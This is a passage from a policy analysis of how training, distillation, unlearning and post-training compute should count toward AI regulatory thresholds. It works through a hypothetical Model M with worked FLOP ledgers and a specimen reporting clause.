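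Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example of what the exclusion can hide. This small language model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from the larger Behemoth. Epoch AI argues that, as such student models become common, compute counts that leave out the teacher could underestimate the students' capabilities.

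Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to a factor of about ten. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Another model was distilled from Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the other figures compare the distilled model's size with its teacher's, which doesn't show how much compute an equally capable model would have needed without a teacher. The factor of ten therefore fits some cases but greatly overstates the saving in others.

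They propose two remedies. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however small the student. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute saved, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Model M's student would fall under EU rules with either remedy. In the United States, the first remedy would not cover the student because Model M is below 10^26. The second would cover it only if the teacher's forward passes counted toward the student's compute.

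Casper and colleagues would count all the compute used to train the teacher, so a developer could not train a large teacher, distil it, and report only the compute used to train the student.

Pistillo and Villalobos use the term "incognito" model for a teacher that its developer never releases. Existing rules can still cover such models, which narrows the loophole. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Producing a commercial student might count as such a use, although the company could reply that the Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Under Californian and New York law, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. The student would still fall outside the definition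 of a frontier model if its own compute count was low enough. Enforcement would also depend on whether regulators look for unreleased models.

The Commission doesn't explain in the annex why it excludes the teacher's training, but there are good practical reasons. The teacher often belongs to another company, which may refuse to disclose how it trained the model. One teacher can also be used to train many students. If Model M were used to train ten, a rule that included its training in each student's total would count a single run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 7.2 × 10^26. The rule would also classify a student with a billion parameters as a model with systemic risk, although it could hold only a fraction of Model M's knowledge.

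The exclusion works best when the teacher has a separate provider with its own duties and the student is clearly weaker, but it works badly when the student is as large as the teacher.

### Unlearned models in fresh weights

A developer can make unlearning last longer by distilling the unlearned model into a student model whose parameters start out random. The student may have a lower compute count than the model it replaces, even if it is as large as its teacher.

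Take the smaller version of Model M, with 40 billion parameters. After pre-training and reinforcement learning, its total is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its provider runs a short unlearning pass and distils the result into a new model of the same size, using 15 trillion tokens. At 8P per token, including the teacher's forward passes, this takes

8 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

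If the count excludes the teacher model's training compute, the new model's total is less than half the teacher's and falls below the threshold. The new model could still be as good at programming as the teacher.

UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the old parameters, gives the opposite result. The Commission counts the compute behind weights used to initialise a model, so the provider has to add the compute for the repair to the original total. With 9 trillion tokens of repair, the total is 1.30 × 10^25. UNDO becomes full distillation as the damage approaches full randomisation, but the count drops suddenly at the end, because a provider who kept even a trace of the old parameters would seem to inherit all of their compute.

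The lower count for the more thorough method does not specifically reward safety, because the provider gets the same reduction if it skips the unlearning and distils the original model unchanged. Anyone with a model slightly above the threshold could reset its count this way if they were willing to pay for the distillation.

The European Commission's broad notion of a model's lifecycle could prevent this. If everything the provider does from the large pre-training run onwards belongs to the same model, the student is a later stage of its parent, and the total is 1.49 × 10^25.

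The Commission's annex, by contrast, lets the provider leave out the training of a parent model "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, this would let a provider leave out a model's own pre-training if the model served as its own teacher. Cursor used Composer 2.5 as its own teacher for part of its training, inserting hints into the model's context and teaching it to behave as if it had seen them. The Commission can't have meant that such a step would remove all the earlier compute from the count.

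A narrower reading makes more sense. When the teacher is an earlier stage of the same model, its training is already in the total, and the exclusion only stops the provider from adding it again. It is less clear whether a student with fresh parameters is the same model or a new one. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Distilling into random parameters over 15 trillion tokens fits that definition well, so the student probably begins its own lifecycle and gets the lower count. A regulator who wanted to close the loophole could reasonably argue the opposite.

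If another company distils the model, the lifecycle argument doesn't apply, because the Commission limits it to work done by or for the provider. The one-third criterion doesn't fit easily either, since the other company hasn't changed the original model.

### Openly available models

Casper and colleagues would make one large exception to their rule of counting everything, by letting a developer leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that it obtained free from others. They argue that the developer often can't find reliable figures for such resources, and that anyone can download the same capabilities without effort, whatever this developer does.

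With this exemption, a company that downloaded Model M and added 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP would report only that amount. If the original developer ran the same pass, it would report 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP for an identical model. The exemption therefore poorly suits a threshold that uses compute as a sign of what a model can do. It makes more sense if the law is meant to address what each company adds to the capabilities already in circulation.

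It also conflicts with current rules. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from the cumulative total but does not exclude open weights, and the American state laws add the original training run regardless of who paid for it. Casper and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators may want special treatment for open models already above a threshold, because modest further training can substantially change what they do. They cite SB 1047's separate limit for fine-tuning as an example.

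Under this exemption, a developer could publish its own half-finished model, download it again, and count only the rest of the training. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would still count resources that the same developer had released recently, for example within the six months before it began work on the new model. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that two partners can't pass an open checkpoint between them to split the total.

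A developer could still wait seven months. But its competitors would have had the same base model during that time, and better methods would have made the model less valuable, so waiting would rarely benefit a company at the frontier. Waiting could suit a company that publishes its models anyway. Regulators would also need to define when work on a new model begins, or a developer could choose a convenient date.

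Composer 2 shows why the partnership rule matters. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, which suggests that Cursor could leave out Moonshot's compute. But Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot describing Cursor's access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". If that agreement makes the companies formal partners in developing Composer 2, the base model's quarter of the compute counts toward the total. If Cursor was only a paying customer, it still did not get the base model for free, although anyone else could get the same parameters without charge.

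## What a reporting rule would have to specify

Whether Cursor has to count Moonshot's compute depends on how a law defines a developer. Many other disputes over counting also arise because a drafter left a choice open. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. A drafter who wants to cover post-training has to make that compromise repeatedly, starting with the choice of what unit to count.

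### Model, family or developer

If every version of a model has its own count, Model M's developer must keep a separate total, and perhaps write a separate report, for each fine-tuned variant. Casper and colleagues point out that two variants may differ by only a little fine-tuning, so many of these reports would be redundant. They suggest regulating model families or developers instead, but leave the details to others.

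A family could consist of all the versions a developer makes from one pre-training run. This saves paperwork, but the rule has to specify how to count parallel versions. If the programming and medical versions of Model M each get 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, each has a total of 9.2 × 10^25. Adding both branches to the shared run gives 1.12 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold although neither version received that much training. Using the highest total for any single version avoids this problem and still covers every family with a version above the threshold.

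Counting by developer is the easiest to check, because a company's yearly compute total should match its chips and invoices. But it reveals little about any one model. A company that trained fifteen models with 7 × 10^24 FLOP each would exceed 10^26 FLOP, while a company that trained one model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would not.

### Activities, rollouts and discarded work

A closed list of activities is easy to follow, but developers can leave out of their count any technique they invent after the list is published. A general principle, such as counting whatever contributes to capabilities, covers new techniques, but companies must pay lawyers to interpret it. Erben and colleagues propose counting everything except named exclusions. This gives developers more to track, and some will try to move work into the excluded categories.

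Whichever form the drafter chooses, the rule should specify at least these five items, because existing rules are unclear or inconsistent on most of them.

| Item | What counting it requires of the developer | What gets through if it is left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | Logging every token the model generates | Methods that use most of their compute for generation |
| Reference passes | Logging the tokens the reference model reads | Little, since the pass mainly limits drift |
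| Discarded rollouts | Logging text before deleting it | Heavy selection, such as keeping one answer in a hundred |
| Abandoned runs | Dividing shared research between models | Expensive searches for a good training method |
| Recomputed activations | Recording the memory settings of each run | Nothing, since the model learns the same either way |

Reference passes are the hardest case to decide. Erben and colleagues go through an example of preference training and find that developers could reuse most of the preparatory work, such as prompts and graded answers, for other models. They could not reuse the reference model's probabilities, which are specific to that training run. Erben and colleagues exclude work mainly when it is reusable, so their reasoning favours counting the passes that compute these probabilities. But if these passes counted, some developers near a threshold would stop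 using them to check how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model.

### Exemptions and the burden of proof

A rule that exempts risk-reducing passes has to specify who proves that a pass qualifies. If the regulator must disprove each claim, it needs enough staff to examine the training data. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would be about three to nine models per staff member, without counting the individual passes for each model.

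In a related case, the EU already requires a provider that contests the presumption of high-impact capabilities to supply the evidence, and the European Commission checks whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Casper and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer.

The drafter must also choose between approving exemption claims in advance and auditing them later. Advance approval lets the fewest false claims through, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model would have to wait for permission or accept that the compute used for the repair counts toward the threshold. An audit lets the developer act at once. Some false claims will succeed, at least until an auditor checks them, so the developer should have to keep test scores from before and after the repair.

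### Estimates near the threshold

The Commission allows a 30% margin partly because compute is hard to estimate in advance. That reason no longer applies once training ends and the developer has logs. A rule could therefore allow 30% for the first estimate and 5% for the final figure. The Frontier Model Forum's limit for approximations is also 5%.

The rule also has to cover estimates whose margin of error includes the threshold. If only the central figure counts, a provider can estimate 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 1.28 × 10^25 without having to notify the Commission. Using the top of the range instead would require a notice for every estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some developers would then file unnecessary notices, but this is a small burden if a notice only leads to a closer look at the figures.

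A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's closed model usually can't find out how many operations the seller used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate this number from the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a $1 million order would count as 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because the seller's price includes a profit and chips generate text inefficiently.

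### The EU timetable

The EU procedure shows how a count can work over time. The smaller version of Model M, for example, has 40 billion parameters. Its pre-training uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and its reinforcement learning uses 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP. If both count, the total is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP.

The provider makes its first estimate before the large pre-training run. If its plans already include the reinforcement learning, the estimate is above 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission, possibly before the model exists. The notice is due "without delay", and at most two weeks after the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold.

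If the provider plans only the pre-training, its estimate is 7.2 × 10^24 and it doesn't have to notify the Commission. It must still monitor its actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's life. The two weeks start when it later commits to the reinforcement learning, because it can then foresee the new total. The model would cross the threshold when about 97% of the reinforcement learning is complete, so the Commission would get much less warning if the two weeks started at the crossing.

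The notice must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations. For this model, the rounded figure is 1.0 × 10^25, which alone doesn't show whether the total is above or below the threshold. The description of the method is more useful because it should show whether the provider counted rollouts and reference passes.

If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not lawfully delay them.

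Erben and colleagues propose that the developer send three notices. It would send the first when it finalises its allocation of chips, typically three to four weeks before training, a more detailed one when training ends, and a third when the model is final. They concede that the first notice has limited value for assessing risk, because there is no model to test. The later two would let the regulator replace a forecast with a measured figure. The Commission's instructions on notification don't require a revised figure after training, although the provider has to keep monitoring.

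### When a released model crosses the threshold

Later passes of post-training or unlearning can take a model over the threshold when it already has customers. Under the EU rules, the provider then has to take on the full duties for a model with systemic risk.

Freezing the count at release would spare the provider this problem, but any training it postponed until after release would go uncounted. With a running count, a provider just below the threshold may stop updating its model, even when the next update would fix a fault. The drafter could reduce that incentive by requiring immediate notice when the model crosses the threshold and giving the provider a few months to complete the evaluations. During those months, however, users would have a model that hadn't completed the required evaluations.

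The rule would also have to specify how often the developer must update the count. Cursor makes several releases a day, so requiring a new filing for every pass would be impractical. A quarterly total would work for small updates, with an updated total due as soon as the developer approves a large pass.

A rule would also have to specify whether a model keeps its status when the provider withdraws the version that crossed the threshold and goes back to the previous one, which lacks the extra training. The Commission treats both versions as the same model, which suggests that the status remains, but its general rule counts only compute that contributed to capabilities. A drafter could let the status lapse once the provider has withdrawn the newer version everywhere, but nobody can ensure that if the provider has published its parameters.

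The EU also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. A provider that released a model in July 2025, kept training it, and crossed the threshold in 2026 therefore seems to have until August 2027 to comply. For these older models, the Commission also doesn't require retraining or unlearning that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but the provider must disclose and justify such cases.

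### The itemised report

A single total is easiest for the developer to report, but it can hide the omission of a whole activity. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that explains the developer's approach and justifies each estimate and exemption. They compare it to companies' filings to financial regulators. These filings help regulators spot problems, and preparing them makes companies more careful.

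An itemised report also remains useful when the rule changes. If a regulator later decides to exclude reference passes, it can subtract that line from old totals. If developers had reported only totals, the regulator would have to ask each of them for a new count.

The main drawback of an itemised report is that it reveals a model's architecture and the size of its dataset, which Erben and colleagues note developers may regard as trade secrets. A drafter could keep the line items confidential and publish only the total and the list of activities. For the first notice, Erben and colleagues ask only for the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic parameters of the architecture.

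Each line needs its own evidence.

| Line | Records the developer keeps | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Token counts, number of steps, batch size | Chip-hours from the data centre |
| Rollouts | Token logs from the machines that generate text, including discarded text | Chip-hours for those machines |
| Reference passes | Settings that name the reference model, and the tokens it read | Repeating a sample of the passes |
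| Updates | Job logs, batch size, saved checkpoints | Repeating the work between two checkpoints |
| Unlearning | Job log, sizes of the forget and retain sets, scores before and after | Testing the model and trying to restore the ability |

The logs should be summaries. Erben and colleagues estimate that one chip fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000, so separate records for each chip would be unwieldy. Average participation, average utilisation and total running time would be enough for most purposes.

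*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that would make such records harder to change later. They cover a training run's data, code and settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the logs, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The developer signs the statement and ties it to the finished model's exact file, so an auditor can confirm that the records belong to that model. A compute rule would have to add the number of chips and the number of tokens, which the statements don't include. A signature can't show that the developer's original entry was true.

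### Checking the figures

Verifying a declared run is easier than finding an undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method for both called compute accounting, and rates its feasibility as medium. A data centre's operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work and classify the rest. They then subtract the verified work from the most the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, the chips were not used for a hidden one.

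Model M's developer would have a large share of its chip time to explain. Its 20,000 chips can supply 175 million chip-hours a year, and pre-training, reinforcement learning and a short unlearning pass use about 70 million of them. In the remaining 105 million, the chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at half of peak speed, enough to pre-train Model M more than twice. The developer may have spent that time answering users, but inspectors would need evidence of it.

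*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that developers could combine receipts, which are verifiable records of what a set of chips has done. Receipts for all of a company's chips could prove that it had trained no model above a given number of FLOP. They could also cover the chips used to answer users, which account for much of the unexplained time in this example.

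Recomputing activations can make the compute that chips perform exceed the compute a developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector might mistake the difference for hidden training, so developers should report recomputation on a separate line, even under a rule that leaves it out of the total.

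No such method would detect a short unlearning pass, which takes about 360 chip-hours on Model M, or 0.0002% of the year's supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that small shares of compute can fall within the margin of error, especially when inspectors rely on analogue sensors. If a developer claims an exemption for such a pass, the regulator has to check the model's behaviour and the job log.

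Erben and colleagues also suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of big data centres, and protecting employees who report violations. They doubt that the AI Act gives regulators the authority to demand data from cloud companies, and the companies may also resist to protect their clients' confidentiality. Whistleblowing doesn't require access to chips, and may be the best way to discover that a developer has labelled ordinary training as unlearning. The Commission has strong powers once it suspects a problem. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026.

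### Tests to use alongside compute

Even a perfect count of compute would miss a capable model that needed little training. Casper and colleagues would add a threshold for cost. A developer could stay below one threshold by switching between text written by experts, which is expensive but uses no compute, and text generated by a model, which is cheap but uses a lot. Staying below both would be harder. The cost threshold also helps when a developer buys a service, since the invoice is exact even if the number of operations is unknown.

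Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. A developer knows neither the evaluation results nor the number of users before training, so these measures can only supplement a first filter based on compute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. MiMo-V2.6-Pro might qualify under this definition regardless of which compute its developer counted. But a developer can't be sure of a model's status before testing it, and that status changes when competitors release better models. The definition would also miss some specialised models that have dangerous abilities despite poor general scores.

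According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing regimes, all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it run for longer on each question, without changing its training compute count. *Beyond Training* therefore treats training compute as a useful first screen that can't govern what happens after training.

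### Revising the rule

A threshold in a statute is predictable but slow to change. Guidelines are easier to change, but the Commission has set no dates for reviewing its own. Casper and colleagues would require updates every three or six months. Erben and colleagues also suggest two reviews a year. They would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP now, so that it covers only the ten or twenty most advanced models. Such a threshold would have to double about every six months to keep pace with growth in training compute.

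Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and Model M would be above it before any post-training. An automatic threshold needs no political decision, but developers could influence it by choosing when to reveal their largest runs, and smaller companies couldn't plan for it.

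Because the rule would change often, it would have to specify which version applies to a model already in training. If the version in force at the start of pre-training applied forever, a developer could avoid later changes by continuing to train an old model. But a company halfway through a run could face duties it couldn't have planned for if every change took effect immediately. A reasonable compromise is to count each pass under the version in force when it started. The threshold itself could change for everyone after six months' notice, since Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months.

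### A specimen ledger for Model M

This ledger covers Model M's pre-training, its reinforcement learning on 7.2 trillion tokens, and the unlearning pass over 200 million tokens. P is the model's parameter count, 400 billion. The chip-hours are for H100 chips running at 10% of peak speed for rollouts and 50% for everything else. The developer abandoned no runs, discarded no rollouts and recomputed no activations. Like the earlier figures, the figures here leave out the compute used for attention.

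| Line | Tokens | FLOP per token | Chip-hours | Pre-training only (FLOP) | Parameter updates only (FLOP) | Everything expended (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 6P | 40.4 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Rollouts | 7.2 trillion | 2P | 16.2 million | – | – | 5.76 × 10^24 |
| Reference passes | 7.2 trillion | 2P | 3.2 million | – | – | 5.76 × 10^24 |
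| Reinforcement learning updates | 7.2 trillion | 6P | 9.7 million | – | 1.73 × 10^25 | 1.73 × 10^25 |
| Unlearning updates | 200 million | 6P | 270 | – | 4.8 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| Unlearning, frozen copy | 200 million | 2P | 90 | – | – | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | | | 69.6 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 8.93 × 10^25 | 1.008 × 10^26 |

Model M exceeds 10^26 only under the last rule. The unlearning pass is too small to appear in any of the totals. If the developer had used UNDO instead, the two unlearning lines would come to 2.88 × 10^25, and the totals would be 1.11 × 10^26 for parameter updates and 1.30 × 10^26 for everything.

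The ledger needs both chip-hours and FLOP, since rollouts take a third as many operations as the updates but two thirds more chip time.

### A specimen clause

The following example text is not from any law. It uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and specifies one option for each choice above.

Under the proposed rule, a model family is one pre-training run and every version the developer trains from it, and the family's total is that of the version with the most compute. The total includes all computation used to update that version's parameters, to generate material for its training, including discarded material, and to run other models that guide its training. The developer must list evaluations, abandoned runs and recomputed activations separately from the total. It may leave out a pass that removes a dangerous ability if tests before and after show that no other ability improved. It need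 not run these tests for passes that together use less than 0.1% of pre-training compute, but it must list them. The developer must estimate the total to within 30% before pre-training, update the estimate every three months and whenever it approves a pass that would add more than 5%, and correct the figure from its logs to within 5% when training ends. It must notify the regulator within two weeks of learning that the total, or the top of its margin of error, will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It must attach an itemised ledger to the notice and keep the records behind each line for five years. The regulator must review the threshold and these provisions every six months, and any changes to the provisions apply only to passes that start afterwards.

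Under this clause, Model M's developer can run about 110 short unlearning passes before it needs the tests in item 4. The model's total is 1.008 × 10^26, so the developer has to notify. If a legislature deleted the words about running other models from item 2, the reference passes would no longer count and the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^25. But the 5% margin in item 5 would also require the developer to count attention. With pre-training texts of 8,000 tokens and rollouts of 32,000, counting attention would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26.
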